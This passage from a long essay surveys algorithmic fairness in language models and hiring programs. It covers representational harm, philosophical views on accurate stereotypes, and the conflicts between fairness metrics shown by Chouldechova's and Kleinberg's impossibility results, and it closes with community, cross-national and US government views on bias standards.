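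The evidence for the claim about readers, such as the experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues, comes mostly from pictures and covers only short periods. The argument therefore gives developers some reason to vary their characters, but how strong that reason is remains unknown. It gives them no reason to misstate the share of nurses who are women when a user asks. A false answer could also do harm, since people who want to change a pattern need to know it exists.

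Sentences can also do harm without affecting who gets a loan or a job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports Safiya Noble's finding that searches for "Black girls" returned mostly pornography. Latanya Sweeney found that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25% more likely to return something about an arrest record. Some scholars call this representational harm, and hold that results like those Noble found would be unfair even if Black women were more likely than other women to appear in pornography.

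This argument does not depend on claims about jobs or wealth. A girl who searches for people like herself has grounds to object to how the results present her, whatever the statistics are. The objection is strongest when the answer is degrading and has little to do with the request. It is much weaker when a story makes the nurse a woman, because nursing is not degrading. An accurate association may therefore deserve correction in one answer and not in another.

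### Accurate stereotypes about individuals

The philosopher Tamar Gendler has examined how accurate stereotypes affect the people who hold them. One of her cases is John Hope Franklin, a Black historian who hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995. A White woman there handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. If most of the Black people in the club were staff, then the base rate (the frequency of a trait in a group) supported her guess that Franklin was staff too.

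In a passage quoted in Idiolect's *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (2014), Gendler concludes that people who reject their society's racial categories must either fail to learn "certain sorts of base-rate or background information" or spend mental effort controlling the associations that come with it.

The woman at the club, however, had better evidence available. Franklin told her that all the attendants wore uniforms. An accurate base rate is a poor guide once someone can see a more relevant fact about the individual. Similarly, a model that reads a full résumé has much better evidence of skill than the applicant's name.

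Even without uniforms, knowing a base rate would not have required her to act on it. Let *p* be the chance that a man is an attendant, *b* the benefit of guessing correctly and *c* the harm of guessing wrong. Acting on the guess is worthwhile only if:

$$p\,b>(1-p)\,c,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

If the insult is nine times as bad as the saved effort is good, a guest should hand a man a ticket without asking only if the probability *p* that he is an attendant is more than 0.9. A guest who believed that 70% of the Black men in the club were attendants could keep that belief and still ask first, so accurate belief and decent conduct are compatible in principle. Gendler argues that people find it tiring to keep such a belief from affecting how they act.

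The Brains Blog's *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue* reports that just knowing a stereotype seems to make people more likely to act on it unwittingly. But it rejects erasing such knowledge, because someone who had never heard of a stereotype could not recognise when it wronged another person. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* argues that people can keep the knowledge without the harm, because stored information does harm only when something activates it, and people can arrange their surroundings so that nothing does. For example, a recruiter could read applications without names.

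Unlike people, programs can also be corrected for one task and left unchanged for another. An employer could use Karvonen and Marks's edit to keep race and gender from influencing hiring decisions, and switch it off when someone asks how many nurses are women. The edit reduces general accuracy somewhat, so the loss Gendler describes remains, but in the best case it is small.

Rima Basu, another philosopher, holds that a belief can wrong someone even if the believer never acts on it. On this view, a guest who silently took Franklin for a servant would have wronged him. Basu also argues that a belief needs more evidence to be justified when it could wrong someone. A 70% base rate might therefore justify an estimate about the club but not a belief about Franklin.

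Critics object that the harm a belief might do has no bearing on the evidence for it or on whether it is true. If they are right, the arithmetic above is enough to justify an estimate, and morality applies only to what people do with it. The dispute matters for models because, as Fuentes and Mueller found, a model can contain a difference by race or gender that doesn't show in its output. If only actions can wrong people, that hidden difference matters because it may affect a later answer. On Basu's view, the difference itself might be wrong, but only if a pattern of activity in a program counts as a belief, which is unsettled.

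Gabbrielle Johnson questions whether people and programs are so different when it comes to bias. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johnson argues that neither can avoid bias altogether because both rely on induction, which means drawing conclusions about new cases from old ones. Old cases alone do not settle which of their features will matter in the next one, so learning from them requires assumptions about which will.

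Johnson's argument does not excuse any particular bias. A recruiter has to generalise from past employees, but can do so from their training rather than their race. The argument is more useful against the idea that removing a biased program leaves an unbiased decision. The encyclopedia cites research by Alex Albright on judges who received bail recommendations based on a risk score. The judges overrode recommendations against cash bail more often for Black defendants than for White ones.

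Leaving race and sex out of the inputs doesn't settle the question either, because proxies for them remain, and what counts as a proxy depends on the definition. Postcodes in the United States predict both race and loan repayment. On one account, a postcode is not a proxy for race, because it also predicts repayment through income and wealth. On another, which the encyclopedia attributes to Hellman, it is a proxy, because housing discrimination helped determine who lives where. The statistics are the same under both definitions, so choosing between them means deciding whether history matters, as in the dispute between Hellman and Eidelson.

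### The case for restraint

People who want developers to correct less can argue that models should be truthful and that some corrections make them say false things, as when anti-bias instructions led models to deny that women were overrepresented in an occupation. This is a strong objection to those corrections, but a weaker one to varying the characters in a story, because an invented character isn't a factual claim. Truthfulness can also require correction. If a model makes every nurse a woman, anyone who learns about nursing from its stories will get a false impression of who does the job.

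Another argument against correction is that users are entitled to form their own opinions, and a company interferes with this when it quietly adjusts what they read. But uncorrected output can also change people's judgments, as it did in Glickman and Sharot's experiments. Respect for users is therefore a reason to tell them what a developer has changed and let them choose where possible, as Google Translate does with its paired translations, rather than a reason to leave everything uncorrected.

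*Algorithmic fairness*, an article on regulation, argues that people have a duty not to discriminate but no duty to undo the effects of past injustice every time they get the chance. It says that collective action to remove the conditions that cause racial disparities would probably work better than requiring developers to fix the results. It still allows that society could place some obligations on developers, on fair terms and with broad public participation.

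This weighs more against Eidelson than against Hellman. An employer who hires to weaken a racial pattern is helping to undo it, while Hellman asks employers only to avoid making an injustice worse. This distinction is harder to apply to language models. A developer who trains a model to stop exaggerating the share of nurses who are women is undoing the model's own distortion, but one who trains it to write equal numbers of male and female nurses is trying to change expectations that the model did not create.

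*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that people may call an algorithm biased only if using it would be unjust by even the most permissive reasonable standard. Its reason is that calling an algorithm biased makes a moral demand on other people, who may reasonably disagree about justice. Libertarian views are among the most permissive it considers, and it argues that even more extreme views would struggle to explain why direct discrimination is acceptable. A model that rejected applicants for their race would probably count as biased by this test, while one that mostly wrote nurses as women probably would not.

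The test is a sensible limit on what people may demand of each other, and perhaps on what a state may force companies to do. It is less relevant to a company's own choices. A publisher may commission stories about male nurses without proving that every reasonable person must want them, and a developer seems to have the same freedom. That freedom is easier to defend when readers have many publishers to choose from than when a few models write for nearly everyone.

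### Fixing values in place

The fear that correction will make present moral views permanent is the most general argument for restraint:

1. Educated people in the past held moral views that now look badly wrong, and some present views will probably look wrong later.
2. If developers train widely used models toward present views, those views will become harder to question.
3. Therefore, developers should correct as little as possible.

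The premise that respectable opinion has been wrong in the past is hard to deny. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A developer who trained a chatbot in 1960 to follow respectable medical opinion would have built that mistake into its answers about homosexuality.

However, an uncorrected chatbot would have learned the same mistake from the same textbooks. The conclusion follows only if leaving a model alone doesn't lock in any moral view, and the evidence on inherited patterns suggests otherwise. The dialect stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found were closest to those of 1933, and Bryson's example of the left hand shows that an association can outlive the belief behind it. Without correction, a model inherits old attitudes in proportion to how much text expresses them, even if no one would defend them today.

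An uncorrected model does more than preserve past morality, because its training text also includes the arguments of people who opposed it. Alizadeh and colleagues found signs that pretrained models learn from these arguments too. A chatbot trained in 1960 would have learned from some early defenders of gay rights. But they wrote far less than their opponents, so next-word training alone would have given their views little weight.

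Both sides therefore have a reason to care more about whether people can change a model's view than about which view it starts with. A written correction has an advantage if the developer publishes it, because people can then read, criticise and reverse it, whereas an inherited pattern has no author to persuade. But a developer can also train a correction into a model so thoroughly that the model stops presenting the arguments against it, which future critics would need.

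Neuman (2026) warns in *Justice After Identity* that training after pretraining may favour a calm, institutional style that acknowledges all perspectives and recommends compromise. A single moderate answer can hide the fact that people hold incompatible views. Neuman argues that models should represent those views accurately and explain the consequences of each, while also protecting people from abuse by majorities. These aims can conflict, because a model that describes every popular view fairly will sometimes have to describe a prejudice fairly, and its developer must decide whether to add that the view is wrong.

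A mistaken moral correction does more damage when many chatbots share it, and so does an inherited prejudice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank whose program turns down people named Jamila because a few Jamilas in its data happened to default. They can borrow elsewhere unless all the other banks use the same program. This favours having models from developers with different standards, though models that learn from largely the same web text may share many of their prejudices anyway.

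### Whether a model can be neutral

Neuman argues that calling a model biased assumes a baseline. That baseline could be equal treatment, representation in proportion to population, individual merit, need or the repair of past wrongs, and these can require opposite changes to the same output. Neuman adds that better measurement cannot settle which baseline to use, because the choice depends on a view about what people are owed.

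Neuman argues that a model trained to speak for everyone, in the language of rights, tolerance and inclusion, would still have a moral position of its own, perhaps that of cosmopolitan liberalism or of the professional culture in education and technology. These values may be defensible, but they could be prominent in a model because certain kinds of text are common, because of who rated its answers, or because a company chose them. Calling the model's output unbiased would make one historical morality the standard for judging all others.

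Neuman takes seriously the possibility that a model could be more impartial than a person. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of society without knowing their own race, sex, class or talents, so that nobody could favour themselves. Real people cannot forget these things, but a language model has no race or income of its own, and it has learned from the writing of people in many different positions. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere" and treats it as a hypothesis, since a model might simply average the opinions in its training text or repeat what its later training rewarded.

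Even a perfectly impartial chooser would still need a moral principle. Suppose that ten people must choose between two societies without knowing which place in it they will get:

| Society | Well-being of nine people | Well-being of the tenth | Average | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 each | 1 | 9.1 | 1 |
| B | 7 each | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The economist John Harsanyi argued that such a chooser should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected well-being, which favours society A. Rawls gave priority to the worst off, which favours society B. Both choosers are impartial between people but choose different societies, so training a model to ignore its users' identities would not settle which of these principles, if either, it should follow.

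Neutrality between groups is a more modest goal, and it is testable. Neuman suggests swapping the demographic labels in a case, keeping the material circumstances constant, and checking whether the model's judgment stays the same. The models that blamed men more than women for the same conduct in a public conflict fail this test, and we don't need an elaborate theory of justice to see that as a problem.

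But the tester has to decide what counts as a circumstance. Suppose two applicants have the same exam score, but one would have scored higher if her school had received its fair share of funding. If the test holds only the exam score constant, a model passes by treating them alike. If it also counts schooling, their circumstances differ, and a model that favours her could pass too. Hellman would count the schooling. Eidelson would ask whether hiring her would help break up a pattern. An employer who cares only about present skill would consider neither.

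## Fairness standards compared on the same cases

Hellman, Eidelson and an employer who cares only about present skill could each favor a different decision about the same two applicants. To make a program follow one of these views, a developer has to turn it into a rule that the program's output either meets or breaks. Researchers have proposed many such rules, and they conflict even in simple cases. Two invented examples, a batch of biographies and a round of job applications, show where the rules conflict.

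### A thousand engineers

Suppose a developer asks a chatbot for 1,000 short biographies of engineers without specifying gender, and 140 of the biographies describe women. Women are 12% of engineers in the chatbot's training text and 16% of working engineers.

| Standard | Women required | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Match the training text | 120 | 20 fewer |
| Match the present workforce | 160 | 20 more |
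| Equal representation | 500 | 360 more |
| Identical treatment when names are swapped | No set number | Depends on what the biographies say |

If women make up 14% of the engineers a model writes on average, a sample of 1,000 engineers will usually include between 118 and 162 women. A sample of this size is therefore barely large enough to show whether the model matches its training text or the workforce, though it is easily large enough to rule out equal representation.

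The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) gives formal versions of these standards. Matching the text and matching the workforce are both cases of what it calls replicated distributions, where frequencies in the output must equal those in a reference data set. Someone has to choose the reference, and "the workforce" is not specific enough. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes an open question about whether search results for "CEO" should show men and women equally or match their shares of chief executives where the user lives. The second option would give users in different countries different results for the same search.

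Equal representation is ambiguous too. The survey has one definition that starts from the occupation and another that starts from the group:

$$P(\text{woman}\mid\text{engineer})=P(\text{man}\mid\text{engineer})$$

$$P(\text{engineer}\mid\text{woman})=P(\text{engineer}\mid\text{man})$$

Suppose a model writes 10,000 characters, 4,000 women and 6,000 men, and 1,000 of them are engineers. The first definition requires 500 female engineers. The second requires 400, because a tenth of the women and a tenth of the men must be engineers. The two definitions require the same number only if the model writes equal numbers of women and men overall.

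The name-swap standard, which the survey calls invariance, applies to the content of the biographies. The developer now uses otherwise identical prompts to request 500 biographies of an engineer named Emma and 500 of one named Oliver. If 60% of the Olivers lead a team but only 45% of the Emmas do, the model fails, regardless of how many women it writes about when the prompt gives no name. A model that copied its training text perfectly would also fail if men led more often in that text.

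The tester must decide which differences between the biographies matter. Requiring the same wording would be too strict, since a chatbot usually writes a different text each time even for the same name, but comparing only length would be too lenient. Identical treatment can also be the wrong goal. For example, Wang and colleagues criticise a benchmark that expects a model to be equally willing to date people of any gender or age.

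Anthis and colleagues argue that deleting every sign of group membership, instead of swapping names, is impossible for language models because such signs run all through ordinary text. In their example sentence, Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" removes the reason the trip was easy and the hint that Alice went to Brazil.

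### Two hundred applicants

Suppose an employer uses a program to score 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and interviews those who score above a cutoff. By the employer's measure, 50 applicants in group A and 20 in group B would do the job well. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. The scores are imperfect but equally informative about both groups.

Equal selection rates, also called statistical or demographic parity, require the employer to interview the same share of each group. Equal error rates require that suitable applicants in both groups be equally likely to be turned down, and that unsuitable applicants in both groups be equally likely to get an interview. Equal meaning, which statisticians call calibration, requires a given score to indicate the same chance of being suitable in both groups. For a yes-or-no result such as an interview, the corresponding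 rule is predictive parity, which requires the same share of those selected from each group to be suitable.

The table keeps group A's results fixed and shows what each standard would require for group B. The employer can use a different cutoff for each group and interview as many people as it likes.

| Group and standard | Interviewed | Suitable among those interviewed | Suitable applicants missed | Unsuitable applicants interviewed |
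|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, throughout | 50 of 100 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| B, equal selection rates | 50 of 100 | 18 of 50 (36%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| B, equal error rates | 32 of 100 | 16 of 32 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| B, equal meaning | 10 of 100 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |

*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that predictive parity tends to matter more to the decision-maker and error rates more to applicants. The employer wants to know how likely an interviewee is to succeed, and under predictive parity that likelihood is 80% for both groups. But a suitable applicant then has an 80% chance of an interview if they are from group A and a 40% chance if they are from group B.

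An employer can also satisfy these standards in ways that defeat their purpose. If it ignored the differences between people in group B and gave them all a score of 20%, the score would be calibrated, because 20% of them are suitable. Yet nobody in the group would pass a 50% cutoff. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) relates such manipulation to redlining, the past practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods.

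An employer can game error rates in a different way, by wrongly rejecting more people from the better-treated group. In the last row of the table, the employer rejects 60% of suitable applicants in group B and 20% in group A. It could close that gap by rejecting another 20 suitable applicants from group A, which would help nobody in group B. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and proposes minimum rates instead. For example, a rule could require that suitable applicants in every group have at least a 70% chance of an interview.

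### Why equal errors and equal meaning conflict

No choice of cutoffs would make group B match group A in every column. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why with a short equation. Let *p* be a group's base rate, PPV the share of selected people who are suitable, FNR the share of suitable people the program misses, and FPR the share of unsuitable people it selects.

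In a group of *N* people, the program selects *pN*(1 − FNR) suitable ones. For each of them, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable ones. Dividing the number of unsuitable people selected by the (1 − *p*)*N* unsuitable people in the group gives:

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\times(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

Suppose the employer wants a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in both groups. The FPR must then be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. Only the first factor differs, and it depends only on the base rate. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the program never selects an unsuitable person.

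Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, independently proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They require calibration within each group, the same average score for suitable people in both groups, and the same average score for unsuitable people in both. Call those two averages *x* and *y*. Calibration makes each group's scores add up to its number of suitable people, so in the hiring example:

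$$50x+50y=50\qquad\text{and}\qquad 20x+80y=20$$

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means the program identifies every suitable person with certainty. If the base rates were equal, giving everyone the same average score would also meet all three conditions, but it would be useless for ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies to human judges as well as programs.

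Both papers discuss a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that Black and White defendants rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend. Both claims can be true because the two groups reoffended at different rates. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. Given those rates, if Northpointe's claim held and COMPAS missed the same share of reoffenders in each group, the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk would be about 1.6 times as high among Black defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

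Whether the gap is unjust depends partly on what happens to people rated high risk. Chouldechova's analysis concerns stricter penalties, but some risk scores are used to decide who gets help, and then a false positive may benefit the person.

### Two beliefs about the data

The proofs take the base rates as given. But reoffending is usually measured by arrests, which can exaggerate racial differences in crime, as Hellman pointed out. Some of the gap between 51% and 39% may therefore not be a difference in behaviour. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) argues that choosing a standard means relying on a belief, often unstated, about such measurements.

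A decision should depend on a quality such as ability, but nobody can observe that quality directly, so measurements such as test scores stand in for it. One belief, "what you see is what you get", holds that these measurements reflect people accurately. An employer who accepts it should treat applicants with similar scores similarly and expect to interview fewer people from the lower-scoring group. The opposing belief, "we're all equal", holds that the groups have nearly the same abilities and that measured gaps are distortions. An employer who accepts this belief should select the same share of each group.

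Friedler and colleagues prove that following the scores achieves its aim if the groups really differ, and that equalising selection rates achieves its aim if the gap in scores is a distortion. When the underlying belief is wrong, equalising the rates disadvantages the group that performs better, and following the scores carries the distortion into the decisions.

A distorted measure of suitability would also make the table of errors inaccurate. Suppose that 50 people in group B are suitable but the employer's measure recognises only 20 of them. Under equal selection rates, the employer appeared to interview 32 unsuitable people from the group, but up to 30 of them may be suitable. Equalising the measured error rates would not reveal this, because those rates are calculated from the same faulty measure.

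Someone can also accept "we're all equal" as a rule for making decisions rather than as a description. The groups may differ now because of something outside their members' control, such as school quality, and the decision-maker may refuse to count that against them. The mathematics is the same either way, but evidence of a real difference in present skill refutes only the description. The rule requires a moral argument, such as Hellman's or Eidelson's.

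The choice of fairness standard can also depend on the decision's purpose. In Friedler and colleagues' example, one college wants to admit the students who have achieved most by the time they apply, while another wants to equalise opportunities between social classes. The first college could reasonably trust test scores as they are, while the second would adjust them.

Nobody can observe ability directly, but evidence can help in choosing between the two beliefs. Friedler and colleagues cite research that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African American students, which is a reason to distrust that particular measure. Each belief may also be partly right. If 35 people in group B are suitable and the measure finds 20, half of the measured gap is real, and neither procedure is quite right.

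The engineer example raises two such questions. The first is whether the training text measures the workforce accurately. Anyone can check that it doesn't, because women are 12% of engineers in the text and 16% in the workforce. The second is whether 16% reflects what women and men would choose under fair conditions. This is much harder to establish, and labour statistics alone cannot settle it.

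### Keeping or changing the status quo

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, sort fairness standards by whether a program that predicted its data without any error would always meet them. They call the standards it would always meet bias-preserving and the others bias-transforming.

In the hiring example, a perfect program would interview exactly the 50 suitable people in group A and the 20 in group B. It would meet the standards of equal error rates and equal meaning, because it would make no errors and everyone it interviewed would be suitable. But it would fail the standard of equal selection rates, because it would interview 50% of one group and 20% of the other. The two standards that conflict in the proofs are therefore both bias-preserving. They differ on how a program's mistakes should be distributed, but both take the data that define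 a mistake as given.

Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of the 20 fairness standards listed in a 2018 review as bias-preserving. They wrote about decisions, but their test also works for the biographies.

| Standard | Would a perfect copy of existing data pass? |
|---|---|
| Equal error rates | Yes |
| Equal meaning of a score | Yes |
| Equal selection rates | Only if the base rates are equal |
| Match the training text | Yes, if it copies the text |
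| Match the present workforce | Yes, if it copies labour statistics |
| Equal representation | Only if the data are already equal |
| Identical treatment when names are swapped | Only if the data treat the names alike |

Matching the model's output to the workforce would change the output but preserve the present division of jobs. The name swap is also a mixed case. Wachter and colleagues qualify their classification of causal discrimination, the nearest standard on their list. They say a perfect program meets this standard if it can predict perfectly without explicitly using a trait such as race or sex.

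Their main example of preserving the past is the program that England used to set exam grades in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It fitted each school's grades to that school's earlier results, as its designers intended, but this was unfair to strong pupils at schools with weak records, who received lower marks than they deserved. The problem disproportionately affected poorer pupils and those from ethnic minorities.

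Wachter and colleagues prefer bias-transforming standards for decisions about people, because using them requires someone to state which inequalities are acceptable. They recommend a conditional form of equal selection rates, which compares only people who are alike in some chosen respect. Suppose 60 applicants in group A and 30 in group B have a relevant degree. If the employer interviews half the graduates in each group and nobody else, it selects 30 people from group A and 15 from group B and still meets the standard. Whether that result is fair depends on whether having a degree is a fair condition, and Wachter and colleagues warn that developers may choose conditions that suit them.

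Wachter and colleagues' two categories are uneven, because "bias transforming" covers any standard that a perfect copy of past decisions might fail, including some with little else in common. *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (2024) objects that the term's technical meaning is not immediately clear. Meeting a bias-transforming standard also doesn't guarantee improvement. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that equal selection rates in lending could backfire if people receive loans they cannot repay, a risk that Eidelson also raised.

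Bias-preserving standards are also hard to apply in practice. To calculate how many suitable applicants it rejected, an employer would have to know how well everyone it rejected would have done in the job. It could find out by hiring some applicants at random, but few employers would do that.

### Whether researchers explain the harm

If every standard depends on such judgments, research on bias should state them. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that most did not examine what makes a pattern a bias. The motivation was vague or missing in 16% of the papers, and another 32% had no apparent moral motivation and often focused on system performance. Even papers with a clear motivation often did not explain which behaviour was harmful, to whom and why.

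The methods often did not fit the stated concerns either. Thirty papers mentioned the unfair distribution of things such as jobs or credit, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many of the others measured stereotypes and assumed they would eventually affect something like résumé screening. Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harm is reason enough to study stereotypes, even without a supposed effect on hiring. They ask researchers to state their moral reasoning and to learn from the people the systems affect.

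Later reviews show little sign of improvement. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) found that 155 of 189 papers from the previous ten years (82%) had no working definition of bias beyond a technical one. According to its abstract, 94 of those 155 were from the last five years, after the 2020 review, but its introduction gives 74 of 136. Neither figure establishes a trend, because the number of papers on bias also grew quickly. In a smaller field, *People's Perceptions Toward Bias and Related Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) found definitions in only two of 15 papers.

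*On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) reports somewhat better figures for 20 papers on cultural bias published in 2025. Fifteen defined bias concretely, but only nine gave clear moral reasons and seven gave specific examples of harm. One person selected and coded this small sample, which covers a narrower subject, so it is weak evidence that the field as a whole has changed.

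### Which standard fits which use

Anthis and colleagues argue that no general-purpose model can be fair in all its uses, because each population and use has its own requirements. They recommend evaluating models in particular contexts.

The right standard for reporting facts is whether they match the world as it is. A user who asks what share of engineers are women should be told 16%, along with the country and year the figure covers. The same standard applies to information about real people. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025), a study of search engines, adopts a bias-preserving standard so that search results represent individuals correctly without adding gender bias.

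Fiction has no true figure to match, so a developer can aim for equal representation, the make-up of the population or more variety, and can let users override the choice. The name-swap standard is easier to defend here than any particular share of women. Readers may disagree about how many fictional engineers should be women, but there is little reason for Emma to lead a team less often than Oliver when the prompts are otherwise the same. A story about sexism in engineering, though, may be meant to show that difference.

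When a user asks about the past, the answer should match the records of the period, because representing groups equally would make it inaccurate. Which records to use depends on the question. Employment records are the better reference for who worked as an engineer in 1950. For imitating a 1950 newspaper profile, the better reference is the newspapers of the time, including their prejudices.

The name swap is a sensible minimum for decisions about people when the trait has no bearing on the decision, but it is not sufficient, because a program can pass it while relying on a test that underrates one group. Equal meaning is a reasonable standard if the employer has good evidence that its measure is accurate and also checks how many suitable people it misses in each group. If the measure is distorted, the employer should replace it, and until then equal selection rates among comparable applicants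 are easier to justify. A lender needs stronger evidence of distortion than an employer does before relaxing its cutoff, because interviewing an unsuitable applicant wastes about an hour, while lending to someone who cannot repay may leave that person bankrupt.

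## What publics, governments and developers take as the standard

Even if each use has a suitable standard, someone still has to choose it. The people a model portrays, the people who use it, governments and developers have all said what they prefer, and they often disagree. Surveys and official documents show which standards these groups favor, but not which is right, since a majority can be prejudiced and a law can be unjust.

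### Communities that rate pictures of themselves

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports a study with three disability organisations. Two are in Kenya and represent people with vision impairments and people of short stature, and the third represents little people in the United States. Each had assembled 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to appear, with descriptions and themes such as education and employment. The researchers gave a sample of the descriptions to three image generators and asked one designated leader from each organisation to rate the results from 1 to 5, aiming for 300 ratings per community.

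The Kenyan blindness organisation wanted image generators to draw braille displays correctly. It also wanted pictures of blind students in education and blind people in careers, to counter the belief that schooling is wasted on blind people because they have few job prospects. This standard differs in kind from the text, world and equality baselines because it concerns how a group is portrayed, while they concern how often it appears. A generator could show the right number of blind people and still fail this standard by showing all of them begging.

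The researchers then compared the leaders' ratings of new images with several automatic scores. In the table, 1 means a score ranked the images in the same order as the leader, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated.

| Automatic score | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Little people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, a common test of whether an image fits the request | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
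| LLaVAScore, a general model's rating of the same thing | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4, a general model, asked to judge representation | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4 after training on the leader's earlier ratings | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

General-purpose scores were therefore a poor guide to what these leaders wanted. Training helped, although the trained model's advantage over LLaVAScore was not statistically significant for any single community. As a filter, the trained model let through 20% to 50% of the images that leaders had rated badly and rejected 10% to 31% of the good ones. The untrained model let through at least 95% of the badly rated images.

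The study does not measure disagreement within a community, because only one person rated each set. The researchers defend this choice by saying that the leaders had first built a consensus with their members, but the data would not show any member's dissent. Even one person's ratings were not very stable. When the leader of the Kenyan blindness organisation rated images a second time, the agreement with the first ratings was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

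### Users who compare corrected pictures

In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked users for their views. They also had GPT-4o rewrite 100 short image requests to avoid stereotypes. For example, "A photo of a Bangladeshi person" became a request for a portrait of a confident, smartly dressed Bangladeshi in a city. The rewriting cut stereotypes by 51% to 69%, depending on the type of request, as measured by their own index, which GPT-4o also scored.

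Seventeen people in the United States then each compared nine pairs of image sets. Of the 153 comparisons, 72 favoured the rewritten version, 66 favoured the original and 15 were undecided. That is effectively a tie, since a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about two times in three.

Some participants wanted both familiarity and variety. One expected a Bangladeshi person to have dark skin and facial hair, but was disappointed to see no men among the pictures of "a beautiful person". Participants may also have chosen an original image for reasons other than the stereotype. The rewriting often replaced one person with a group and removed local detail, and for "a photo of a felon" the new images no longer seemed to fit the request. It also left some stereotypes in place; for example, every dietitian still looked female.

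The disability leaders judged pictures of their own communities, whereas Barve and colleagues' participants mostly judged pictures of others. The participant who described a Bangladeshi person was unsure what Bangladeshis look like and thought of Indian friends. A developer who trains a model on users' preferences could therefore please the people who request a picture while harming the people it depicts.

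Giving users more control doesn't remove that conflict. De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2023) built *DiffusionWorldViewer*, a tool that shows the mix of genders, races and ages in a generator's images and lets the user change it. They tested it with 18 people and argue that it turns a hidden choice into a conscious one, but users can still choose a stereotype.

All three studies are small and concern pictures. Much of what people judged, such as clothing, posture and background, need not appear in text. The results are decent evidence that no single portrayal satisfies everyone, but they don't show how many of a chatbot's fictional engineers people would want to be women.

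### Values that differ between countries

The disagreement is wider across countries. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten questions from international values surveys, on topics such as trust in other people, the importance of God and whether homosexuality is justifiable. They compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. By default, the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

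When told to answer like a person from a particular country, the three newest models moved closer to that country's real answers for 71% to 81% of countries. The instruction did not help for the rest. Better language skills do not reliably help either. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models in four languages and found no consistent link between how well a model handles a language and how closely its answers match the opinions of people who speak it.

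If a developer trains a chatbot to treat homosexuality as entirely acceptable, most people in Denmark would probably say this removes a prejudice, while most people in a country where the average answer is "never justifiable" might say it adds a foreign bias. This disagreement is not a reason for the chatbot to give each country its own average, since a gay user in the second country would be worse off with a chatbot that repeated the majority's view. The survey shows that the developer has to take a side, because neither answer is neutral between the two countries.

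### The American order on "woke AI"

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump signed on July 23, allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed in accordance with two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments unless a user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

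For factual answers, the order adopts the world baseline. Its main example is an image model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, which is the same kind of error as Gemini's images of soldiers. A chatbot would also fail this standard if it denied that women are overrepresented in an occupation where they are.

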